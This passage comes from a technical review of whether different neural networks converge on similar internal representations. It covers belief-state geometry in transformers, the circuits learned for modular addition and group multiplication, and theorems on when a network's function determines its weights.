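In this example, anyone who knows the chance of heads can work out the belief, so a network that predicts the next flip well already has the belief. In other processes, the chances for the next symbol aren't enough to work out the belief. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random bit. Both should give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 1. But if it is 1, the first observer knows that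 a 0 must follow, while the second knows only that the random bit comes next.

A predictor that kept only its next-symbol probabilities would merge these two histories and predict less well one step later. In general, an ideal predictor must distinguish any two histories that imply different probabilities for any part of the future, but it can merge histories that imply the same probabilities for the whole future. The belief state contains exactly the information needed to do this if the hidden process has no redundant states. Infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same data, so the argument applies to the smallest description of the process.

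The argument holds strictly for a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and has to carry everything it will need in its current state. A transformer can access all the earlier symbols, so it could keep the raw history and work out the rest when needed, like the Bob who used the whole of X₁ as his latent variable. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

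### A fractal in the residual stream

The main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. At each step, the process stays in the same state with 90% probability or moves to one of the other two, with 5% probability for each. It then emits the new state's own symbol 85% of the time.

A belief about three states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each symbol moves every possible belief towards one corner and shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller one. The next symbol does the same to that smaller triangle. After many symbols, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern of triangles within triangles.

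Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer of width 64 to predict the next symbol. They recorded its final residual stream for every possible input of up to ten symbols and used linear regression to predict the exact beliefs from these activations. The activations formed the predicted fractal when projected onto a plane found by the regression.

A flexible enough regression can find patterns that aren't there, so they ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the regression's error fell as the network's predictions improved. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the middle of the triangle.

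The earlier theorem about last layers doesn't explain this result. With three symbols, identical predictions determine only two log-ratios, so they determine at most two of the 64 dimensions. Also, beliefs in Mess3 are a linear function of the probabilities, not of their logarithms.

But Mess3 can't show whether a network tracks more than the next symbol, because its next-symbol probabilities determine the belief state. So the team also used a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which imply the same next-symbol probabilities. The regression failed on each layer alone but worked on all layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol probabilities. This is good evidence that the network kept information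 about the more distant future, but weaker evidence of a shared geometry than a match within one layer would be, because a regression on all layers has more numbers to combine.

Optimal prediction doesn't require a network to represent its beliefs linearly, either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the XOR process perfectly without a linear representation. The theory therefore explains what information two ideal predictors would share, but something about training must explain why they encode it so similarly.

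### How attention approximates the update

The exact update is sequential, because each belief depends on the one before. Attention works on all positions at once and adds up a contribution from each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived what a single attention layer could do under this restriction. If each contribution depends only on the symbol at its own position, the natural approximation is

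constrained belief = starting belief + Σ (belief given only symbol s − starting belief)

where the sum runs over all the symbols so far, and each term is that symbol's effect on the belief about the current state. For the dealer, one head raises the probability of coin A by 0.24. The effect shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with every further flip, because the dealer may have swapped coins since. The sums differ from the exact beliefs:

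| Flips | Exact belief in coin A | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, tails | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Heads, heads | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Heads, heads, heads | 0.86 | 1.09 |

The last sum is not even a valid probability. A later step has to correct these values, and in a transformer the feed-forward block after attention can do so.

Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of labour in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. The activations formed a fractal matching the constrained formula after attention, and the fractal of exact beliefs after the feed-forward block. The theory also predicts that a symbol's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the chance of moving to each of the other states. When x was 0.15, the attention weights decayed by about the predicted factor of 0.55 per step, almost regardless of which symbols appeared.

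The theory also predicts when one attention head isn't enough. If x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so a symbol's influence should alternate between positive and negative. One head can't reproduce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head learned a distorted version of the beliefs and predicted worse, while those with two heads used one for the positive contributions and the other for the negative ones.

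Of the theories so far, this one comes closest to predicting an algorithm in a trained network with nonlinear steps, but the agreement isn't complete. The symbol embeddings at the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction from the prediction, which the team couldn't explain. The activations after attention matched the formula closely when each state emitted its own symbol between 20% and 60% of the time, but the match gradually weakened outside that range. The theory also doesn't describe how the feed-forward block transforms one fractal into the other, or why training finds this solution.

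### Several hidden processes at once

Beliefs about a complicated world could take up a very large number of dimensions. If two dealers flip coins independently, an observer can keep a separate belief about each, which takes two numbers, or a probability for each of the four combinations, which takes three because the probabilities add up to 1. For five independent processes with three states each, separate beliefs take 10 dimensions, while probabilities for every combination take 242.

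In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such processes at once. They combined the five outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so nothing in the input revealed that there were five processes. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas joint beliefs would have needed 135. Each process had its own plane, nearly perpendicular to the others.

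They then replaced some tokens with random ones. The observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so the exact beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and keeping a separate belief about each process loses some information. The transformers' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With enough noise, the representations later expanded and the transformers recovered the missing accuracy. So training seems to favour separate beliefs even when they aren't optimal, which would make two networks more alike than optimal prediction requires. Recurrent networks showed a similar preference, but the pattern was less clear in the larger ones.

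### Language models and natural text

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in language models reading the output of hidden processes they had never trained on. They gave six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families sequences of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov processes, 40 in all. By the last 5,000 letters, a linear regression could recover the beliefs from the activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

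If linear maps recover the same beliefs from two models, the parts of their activation spaces that encode those beliefs are related by a linear map. But the regression scores may exaggerate the match. For most kinds of process, the beliefs were also surprisingly easy to recover from sequences with only short-range patterns. The largest Qwen model also typically predicted only about as well as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

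Balcells and colleagues therefore also replaced the encoded belief with a different one in the activations at the last ten positions. The models' predictions shifted towards those that the new belief implied. Injecting a random belief had no such effect. This shows that the models use something in the subspace that encodes the belief, though possibly only the part that gives the probabilities of the next letter.

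Natural text has no known small hidden process, so nobody can calculate the exact beliefs to look for. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) therefore adds one. Jerpelea had Gemma 2 2B write ordinary text while steering it along one of eight feature directions at a time. The active direction usually stayed the same from token to token but occasionally moved to a neighbour on a ring. A regression on the activations of a small transformer trained on this text recovered the exact belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. For a second transformer, trained on text in which the direction jumped anywhere on the ring, the R² on the same documents was 0.41. Most of the first transformer's score therefore probably comes from recognising the current direction from the words, and only the difference of 0.08 seems to come from learning how the direction moves.

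In principle, a hidden Markov process with infinitely many states can generate any collection of text. Its belief state would have far more dimensions than any network, so the network would have to compress it. The 2024 paper leaves open what such a network would discard. Two models could keep different parts of the belief and predict equally well. Models also may not track even a simple state consistently. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites a warning that models can pass standard tests for a "world model" while keeping an incoherent state.

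### When predictions are only similar

The argument from optimal prediction also assumes ideal predictors, but trained networks are at best nearly ideal. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks whether two machines that behave almost alike must have similar internal states.

A transducer is a hidden Markov process that also takes inputs. For example, a two-state machine could alternate between outputting 0 and 1 when the input is "continue", and pause the cycle when the input is "stay". A four-state machine could do the same thing less efficiently. Merging its states in pairs gives the two-state machine, with the same outputs and moves between states. Cifuentes calls such a merger a reduction, and an approximate reduction allows a small error in each step. If every machine with a given behaviour reduces to the same small machine,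 they all share its structure.

The answer depends on the kind of machine:

- With no restriction on the hidden states, it is no. Some simple behaviours have implementations with no common core, even if the reductions allow large errors.
- Linear transducers represent the state as a vector and update it by multiplying it by a matrix. The smallest one for a given behaviour is unique up to an invertible linear map. If its state has finitely many dimensions, the smallest linear transducer for any sufficiently similar behaviour reduces to it, with an error at most proportional to the difference in behaviour.
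- In a predictive transducer, the state says nothing about the future beyond what the visible history says. The smallest one has one state for each group of histories with the same future. Two of these can differ greatly even when the behaviours are almost identical, because a very rare history may lead to completely different futures. They are similar only if the behaviours nearly agree after every possible history, including the rare ones.

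The linear result is the most encouraging for neural networks, but its condition is stricter than it sounds. The theorem measures the difference in behaviour over sequences of any length, so a coin that lands heads 50% of the time is as far as possible from one that lands heads 51% of the time, because enough flips will distinguish them. Two networks whose behaviour differs slightly but persistently would fail the condition for the same reason. Cifuentes says similar results hold for other measures of distance. The predictive result has the additional problem that training gives little weight to rare histories, much as the KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens.

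Both results also assume that networks contain transducers of the right kind. Experiments on belief states give some evidence for predictive transducers, but Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found a linear transducer in a modern model.

### The same beliefs by different steps

When one linear transducer reduces to another, the map between them carries over the updates as well as the states. Applying the map to a state and then updating it gives the same result as doing these steps in the opposite order. This is a stronger correspondence than a shared subspace because it also matches how the vectors change from one symbol to the next.

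The need to track belief states doesn't determine how a network computes them. If the vector at every position encodes the correct belief, the change between neighbouring positions must follow the Bayesian update, however the network computed the vectors. Keenan Pepper found in 2024 that recurrent networks also represent the belief states of Mess3 and the XOR process. A recurrent network must compute each belief from its previous state and the new symbol. The one-layer transformers instead added up separate corrections for all the symbols and then applied a nonlinear transformation to the sum. The two kinds of network therefore reached the same beliefs by different algorithms.

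Two transformers might differ in a similar way. With enough layers, one of them could in principle combine the update tables for neighbouring symbols, then for neighbouring pairs, and so on, until it had a single table for the whole sequence. It would then reach the exact belief without computing the constrained one.

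## Modular addition: one task, several trained solutions

Two networks can track the same beliefs by different steps, but on most tasks this is hard to check. Modular addition is easier to study because researchers can run a small network on every possible input, inspect all its weights, and compare what they find with a theory of which features training should produce.

The network receives two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and has to return the remainder when a + b is divided by p. A clock works this way with p = 12, so nine hours after 5 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Experiments usually use a prime, such as 59 or 113. The input represents each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it doesn't show that 6 comes after 5. In principle, the network could memorise the answers to all p² pairs.

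### Adding angles

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on this task and concluded that it treats numbers as angles. With p = 12, the method works like this:

1. Place each number t on a circle, at an angle of t × 30°. This puts 5 at 150° and 9 at 270°.
2. Add the angles. The sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.
3. Give each possible answer c a logit equal to the cosine of the angle between this direction and c's own position. The number 2 sits at 60°, so its logit is 1, the highest possible.

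In symbols, t becomes the point (cos wt, sin wt), where w = 2πk/p, and the logit of c is cos(w(a + b − c)). The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. With k = 5, each step is 150° instead of 30°. Then 5 is at 30° and 9 is at 270°, and these angles add up to 300°, the position of 2. If p is prime, every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 gives the right answer, and higher frequencies repeat these in mirror image.

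One circle is enough, but it leaves the right answer barely ahead of its neighbours. A second circle helps, because numbers that are close together on one are often far apart on the other:

| Steps from the right answer | Logit, frequency 1 | Logit, frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
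| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead over the runner-up grows from 0.13 to 1. Trained networks typically use several circles at once. These circles are built from the same Fourier waves that put the months in a circle, but here the waves come from the arithmetic, not from text statistics.

### Why training should favour Fourier features

Many other networks could solve the task, so the theory has to explain why training finds this solution. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derive this solution by maximizing the margin, which is the smallest lead, across all inputs, of the right answer's logit over the highest wrong one. Doubling all the weights would increase the margin without improving the method, so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem connects the margin to training. If the loss includes a penalty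 on large weights, then as that penalty shrinks toward zero, the networks with the lowest loss approach the largest possible margin for their size.

Their network has one hidden layer and no biases. Each neuron adds a weight u(a) for the first number to a weight v(b) for the second, squares the sum, and adds the result, weighted by w(c), to the score for each answer c. The square includes the product u(a)v(b). If both weights are cosine waves, this product includes the cosine of the summed angles, because cos x cos y = ½[cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)]. Neurons whose waves have different phases (starting points) can cancel the unwanted terms.

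The theorem assumes at least 4(p − 1) neurons, training on all p² pairs, and an unusual measure of weight size, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths where ordinary weight decay adds up squares. Every network with the largest possible margin then has two properties:

- Each active neuron uses a single frequency, the same one in u, v and w.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

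The first property holds because a neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of three strengths, one each for u, v and w. If a neuron splits its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2, so each product falls to 35% of its single-frequency value. The two products add up to only 71% of that value, so the neuron contributes more by concentrating on one frequency.

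The second property follows because all wrong answers must also have the same logit at the optimum. A few cosines can't achieve this when p is large. But when all (p − 1)/2 cosines have equal strength, they sum to (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −½ for every wrong one.

Two such networks with the same total weight therefore make identical predictions, so the theorem about last layers implies that the parts of their hidden layers that affect the predictions are the same up to a linear map. Their individual neurons needn't match, because the phases can vary as long as the phase of w is the sum of the other two.

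Morwani and colleagues also construct a correct network without Fourier features. It memorises each input pair with two dedicated neurons, 2p² in all, and has a lower margin than the Fourier solution. When they trained networks of 500 neurons with p = 71, almost every neuron ended up with exactly one frequency, and the frequencies were spread nearly evenly, as predicted. In networks with ReLU units and ordinary weight decay, one frequency typically made up about 90% of the power in a neuron's input weights. The proof doesn't cover these networks, but their features seem to take nearly the same form.

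### The same method on other groups

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, called S₅, in which combining two elements means doing one shuffle after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve all such tasks by one method. It relies on matrix encodings, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. (Mathematicians call these representations, in a different sense from a network's.) The network would:

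1. look up the matrices for a and b,
2. multiply them to get the matrix for the combination ab, and
3. multiply that by the inverse of each candidate c's matrix and add up the diagonal entries of the result, a total that is largest when c = ab.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the last step gives 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so adding angles is a special case of the matrix method. Each frequency w gives a different encoding.

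In their main network, trained on S₅, Chughtai and colleagues found two encodings. The "sign" is +1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The "standard" encoding uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and deleting the rest did not hurt performance. Deleting the standard encoding of ab from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

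They then trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each. Every network was consistent with the method, but the networks differed in which encodings they learned, how many, and in what order. Across 50 seeds on S₅, networks most often learned two encodings, usually the sign and the standard one. Some learned others, but none learned the one with 6 × 6 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality but against the strong form, in which networks also share specific features and circuits.

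The margin theory predicted what kind of features Chughtai and colleagues' networks would learn, but not how many. Morwani and colleagues extended their theorem to groups including S₅, where the optimum contains all six nontrivial encodings. Chughtai and colleagues' networks, which had ReLU units, ordinary weight decay and only part of the data to train on, mostly learned two of them.

### Matrices or cosets?

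Stander and colleagues dispute that networks trained on shuffles multiply matrices at all. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), they reverse-engineered networks trained under the same conditions. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), Stander's team found circuits based on cosets, which refuted the claim that the matrix method is universal.

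A coset is a block of elements that are alike in some respect. The shuffles that move the first card to fourth place form a coset of S₅, and so do the odd shuffles. A network can use cosets to combine two shuffles without multiplying matrices. If the first shuffle moves a card from first place to fourth, and the second moves the card in fourth place to second, then together they move the card from first to second. Enough facts like this identify the combined shuffle.

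The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they involve the same subspaces. A 5 × 5 table of which place each card moves to contains the same information as the standard encoding, and a linear map converts one into the other, apart from a constant. The sign likewise indicates only whether a shuffle is in the even or odd coset. Deleting the subspace of the standard encoding would therefore damage either kind of circuit. A network's dependence on that subspace shows which quantities it uses, but not whether it computed them by multiplying matrices.

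Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) re-examined these networks in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They described a structure they called a ρ-set circuit and checked their account with compact proofs, which are formal guarantees of a network's performance.

### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute concerns modular addition itself. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and argued that the networks use two different algorithms. Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on circles.

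The clock algorithm is Nanda and colleagues' method. To add two angles, it has to multiply coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

with a similar formula for the sine. Attention can supply the multiplication, because it multiplies one set of quantities computed from the input by another.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which lands somewhere inside the circle. The midpoint is

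cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Its direction depends on the sum of the inputs and its distance from the centre on their difference. These are some pairs whose sum is 2 modulo 12:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30° | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 30° | 0.87 |
| 5 and 9 | 210° | 0.5 |
| 4 and 10 | none | 0 |

The directions 30° and 210° point opposite ways along the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

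Doubling the angle gives both ends of the line the same direction, since 2 × 30° is 60° and 2 × 210° is 420°, which is equivalent to 60°. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU units compute an absolute value. For 5 and 9, the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25). The first new coordinate is 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18. The second, calculated the same way with the axes turned by 45°, is 0.35. The point (0.18, 0.35) lies at about 63°, and the nearest number on the circle is 2, at 60°.

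The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 4 and 10, because the midpoint of any such pair is the centre, whatever the pair's sum. An odd p has no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite still have small logits, because the logit formula multiplies the clock's cos(w(a + b − c)) by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The network again compensates by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

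Several tests help distinguish the two algorithms. In the pizza algorithm, a small change to either input's vector has the same effect on a logit, since the vectors are only averaged. The effects of changing each input had a cosine similarity of 99% in a network with attention fixed to be uniform, and 33% in one with ordinary attention. The logit of the right answer also depended strongly on a − b in the first network but not in the second. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the first network's logits, while the clock formula explained 75%.

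Zhong and colleagues tested what determines which algorithm a network learns by varying how much of its attention pattern could be learned, from none to all of it. As this share increased, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed a larger share to learn the clock, which the team attributes to their more capable linear layers. Some networks near the transition may use both algorithms, with different circles for each.

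Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly passed the test for circular embeddings, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. However, the test requires each of the four main directions of variation to be a nearly pure wave, so it might also reject a network with two circles of equal size, because the analysis could mix their waves. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study.

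### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. Since 12 = 3 × 4, the theorem lets us add modulo 12 by adding modulo 3 and modulo 4. For 5 + 9, the remainders are 2 + 0 = 2 modulo 3 and 1 + 1 = 2 modulo 4. The numbers from 0 to 11 with the first remainder form the coset {2, 5, 8, 11}, and those with the second form the coset {2, 6, 10}. The answer is 2, the only number in both.

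A prime can't be split like this, so McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets, runs of neighbouring numbers on a network's circle. On the circle with frequency 1, a wave that peaks at 2 is positive for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With frequency 5, the numbers appear in the order 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7, and a wave that peaks at 2 is positive for 4, 9, 2, 7 and 0. Only 0, 2 and 4 are in both sets, and both waves are strongest at 2.

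McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to single out the right answer grows only with the logarithm of p. By their formula, when p is 59, five random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer leads every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. Nine are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger.

They tested the account on networks with one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' architectures. In the first hidden layer, nearly every neuron's input was the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* of the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves left accuracy unchanged over a wide range of training settings. In later layers of transformers, the fit also had to include waves in *a* + *b*. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

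The claim of a common algorithm is weaker than it may sound. A wave is by definition positive on a run of neighbours, so once we know the neurons are waves, it follows almost automatically that they respond to approximate cosets. The clock and the pizza also count as one algorithm only because the template omits how a network combines the waves, which is where they differ. McCracken and colleagues compare the algorithm to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. The extension to shuffles rests on Stander and colleagues' coset circuits, and the extension to other groups is a conjecture.

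In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock and pizza networks don't differ even at that step. If a neuron's input is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), the phases φ and φ′ determine the shape that the layer's inputs form. When the two phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs depend only on the midpoint of the points for a and b, so they fill a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. When the phases are independent, the layer keeps the two points separate, and the circle for a and the circle for b together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the clock's single circle of angle sums.

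They examined hundreds of trained networks with four architectures. Networks with three of these architectures, including both that Zhong and colleagues used, had nearly equal phases. In the examples they plotted, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within one frequency, and the points formed a disc. One of these examples was a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Only the fourth architecture, which feeds the two embeddings to the hidden layer side by side instead of mixing them first, produced a torus. They also counted the holes in each layer's set of points, since a torus, a circle and a disc have different numbers of holes. Both the torus and the disc became a circle of answers in later layers or at the output.

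This is good evidence that networks with ordinary attention don't use the clock algorithm, as first described, in their first hidden layer. McCracken and colleagues' replacement test supports this conclusion because it changed the neurons rather than only measuring their shape. But the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in gradients and logits still need an explanation, so the two architectures may differ in some respects.

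Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the fourth architecture in the same way as the others because a linear map flattens the torus into the disc, but that map can't be reversed. A network with a disc can't distinguish 5 + 9 from 9 + 5 in its first layer, as a network with a torus can. All four architectures go from points on circles for the inputs to a circle of answers, but they don't all use the same intermediate representation.

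### Why seeds choose different frequencies

None of these accounts predicts which frequencies a particular network will use. For a prime modulus p, this is because relabelling the numbers can turn one frequency into another without changing the task. The relabelling replaces every number t with d × t, modulo p, where d is any number from 1 to p − 1. Since d × a + d × b = d × (a + b), every correct sum is still correct. McCracken and colleagues use this relabelling to convert every neuron to frequency 1 before comparing them.

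The same trick works modulo 12 for the two frequencies in the first example. Multiplying by 5 turns 5 + 9 = 2 into 1 + 9 = 10. On the ordinary clock face, 1, 9 and 10 are at 30°, 270° and 300°, which are the angles of 5, 9 and 2 at frequency 5.

Random starting weights aren't biased toward any label either. So if p is prime and the training pairs are chosen at random, every frequency must be equally likely over many seeds, and the frequencies learned in a single run depend only on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces that chance to the starting weights. In its idealised analysis of training, the frequencies within a neuron grow independently, and the one with the smallest initial phase gap stays ahead throughout. The encodings of S₅ differ in size and other properties, so they don't have this symmetry, which would explain why some were much more common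 than others.

The margin theorem predicts that a network will use every frequency, which would leave no choice of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found about p/2 frequencies in networks that resemble the theorem's, with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings. The number fell to a handful when they added either trained embeddings or another layer, and they don't know why.

Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the p numbers, so CCA gives a score of 0 for the embeddings of two networks that share no frequencies. With p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and if each network used four at random, 74% of pairs would share none. Two such networks could still follow the same steps, and if relabelling the numbers mapped one network's frequencies onto the other's, it could turn one network into the other.

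The same is true of the last layer. Two such networks both assign nearly all the probability to the right answer but differ in which wrong answers get most of the rest. Nielsen and colleagues constructed similar pairs of models by hand, but here training from different seeds can produce one.

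## When a network's function determines its weights

Two modular addition networks with different frequencies can both get every sum right, but they don't compute exactly the same function. Several theorems show that, for some kinds of network, two networks compute exactly the same function only if their weights are the same, apart from a few rearrangements that don't change the function.

Theorems showing that a network's function determines its weights are the only results that predict shared circuits outright. When such a theorem applies to two networks that compute the same function, each neuron in one has a partner in the other with matching connections, so the networks share every representation and every step of the computation. However, large trained models don't meet the theorems' conditions.

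### Tanh networks

The oldest of these theorems concern networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. With one input, one output and one hidden layer, such a network computes

f(x) = s + Σ aᵢ tanh(wᵢx + bᵢ)

Reordering the hidden units doesn't change this sum. Neither does flipping the signs of all three of a unit's numbers, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). A network with three hidden units therefore has 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent settings of its weights.

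Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that there are no others, as long as the network has no redundant units. A unit is redundant if:

- its outgoing weight a is zero, so it never affects the output,
- its incoming weight w is zero, so it only adds a constant, or
- another unit has the same w and b, or the same pair with both signs flipped, so one unit could replace the two.

*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) credits Sussmann with these conditions for networks with any number of inputs and one output, and extends them to several outputs.

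The key step is to show that tanh units with different weights can't cancel one another out. For a single input x, one way to see this is to let x take complex values. The function tanh(t) has poles, points where it becomes infinite, at t = iπ/2 and at regular intervals above and below it. A unit's poles all have real part −b/w, and the lowest one above the real line is at height π/(2|w|).

A unit with the largest |w| has a lower lowest pole than any unit with a smaller |w|. Any other unit with the same |w| has its poles at a different horizontal position, because its bias is different. No other unit can therefore cancel this pole, so it must appear in f. Its position determines w and b, up to a shared sign, and its strength, a/w, then determines a. For example, 3 tanh(2x − 1) has its lowest pole above x = 0.5, at a height of π/4, with a strength of 1.5. The height gives |w| = 2. If we take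 w as positive, the horizontal position gives b = −1 and the strength gives a = 3. Subtracting this unit and repeating the procedure recovers all the others. Two networks that compute the same function have the same poles, so they have the same units.

In 1994 Charles Fefferman proved a similar theorem for tanh networks of any depth. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) explains that his proof also recovers the network from the points where the function breaks down. Near a pole of a first-layer unit, the input to a second-layer unit takes on enormous complex values, so infinitely many second-layer poles cluster around the first-layer pole. How the poles cluster determines both the number of layers and the weights. Fefferman had to assume certain patterns of connections and rule out some coincidences among the weights and biases, and he remarked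 that it would be interesting to find the weakest conditions that suffice.

Trained networks never match exactly, so it matters whether nearly equal functions imply nearly equal weights. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) partly answers this for networks with one hidden layer. If the functions computed by a sequence of networks converge to that of a network without redundant units, their weights also converge to its weights, up to reordering and sign flips. But the proof is by contradiction and doesn't establish how close the functions have to be for the weights to be close. If a network is almost redundant, the functions may have to be extremely close, and *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* shows that even detecting near-redundancy is computationally hard.

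### ReLU networks

ReLU units have a scaling symmetry rather than a sign symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. In the first XOR network, for instance, 2 relu(a + b − 1) is the same as relu(2a + 2b − 2).

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, studied networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. For each such architecture, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and scaling. The construction proves that such networks exist, but not that typical trained networks are among them.

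Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed how to recover the weights of many ReLU networks from their outputs. A ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks the inputs where some neuron switches on or off. If the network has two inputs, the creases of first-layer neurons are straight lines, and the equations of these lines give the first layer's weights up to scale and sign. A deeper neuron's crease bends where it crosses the crease of an earlier neuron.

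The size of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons. Suppose a second-layer neuron switches on when w × relu(x) + relu(y) exceeds 1. For negative x, its crease is the horizontal line y = 1. For positive x, the crease follows y = 1 − wx until it reaches y = 0. If the slope changes from 0 to −3 at x = 0, then w is 3.

Rolnick and Körding proved that, except for a set of networks with probability zero, this method recovers the architecture and the hidden layers' weights if neighbouring pieces always have different slopes and the creases of every two connected neurons cross. They tested it on networks with random weights and networks trained to classify handwritten digits or memorise 1,000 random points. It recovered first layers very accurately in networks with up to four layers. They tested second-layer recovery in networks whose first layer had ten neurons, and there it sometimes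 missed a small fraction of the weights.

Some of those misses are unavoidable. If a second-layer neuron is off whenever a particular first-layer neuron is on, slightly changing the weight between them has no effect on the function. Networks with such extra freedom make up a set of positive measure, so they aren't rare coincidences like networks in which two units have exactly equal weights. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the number of directions in which the weights can change without affecting the function varies between networks of the same architecture.

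### Attention layers

Attention layers have much more freedom. A head computes its attention scores by multiplying activations by a query matrix and a key matrix and taking dot products of the results. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix, and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of that matrix, leaves the dot products unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes the same freedom between a head's value and output matrices, and notes that the heads can also be reordered.

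The smallest GPT-2 model has 144 attention heads, each 64 dimensions wide. Two free 64 × 64 matrices per head add up to about 1.2 million numbers that could change without affecting any output. These changes would make a comparison of raw weights misleading, but the circuit would stay the same because they don't alter where a head attends or what it writes to the residual stream.

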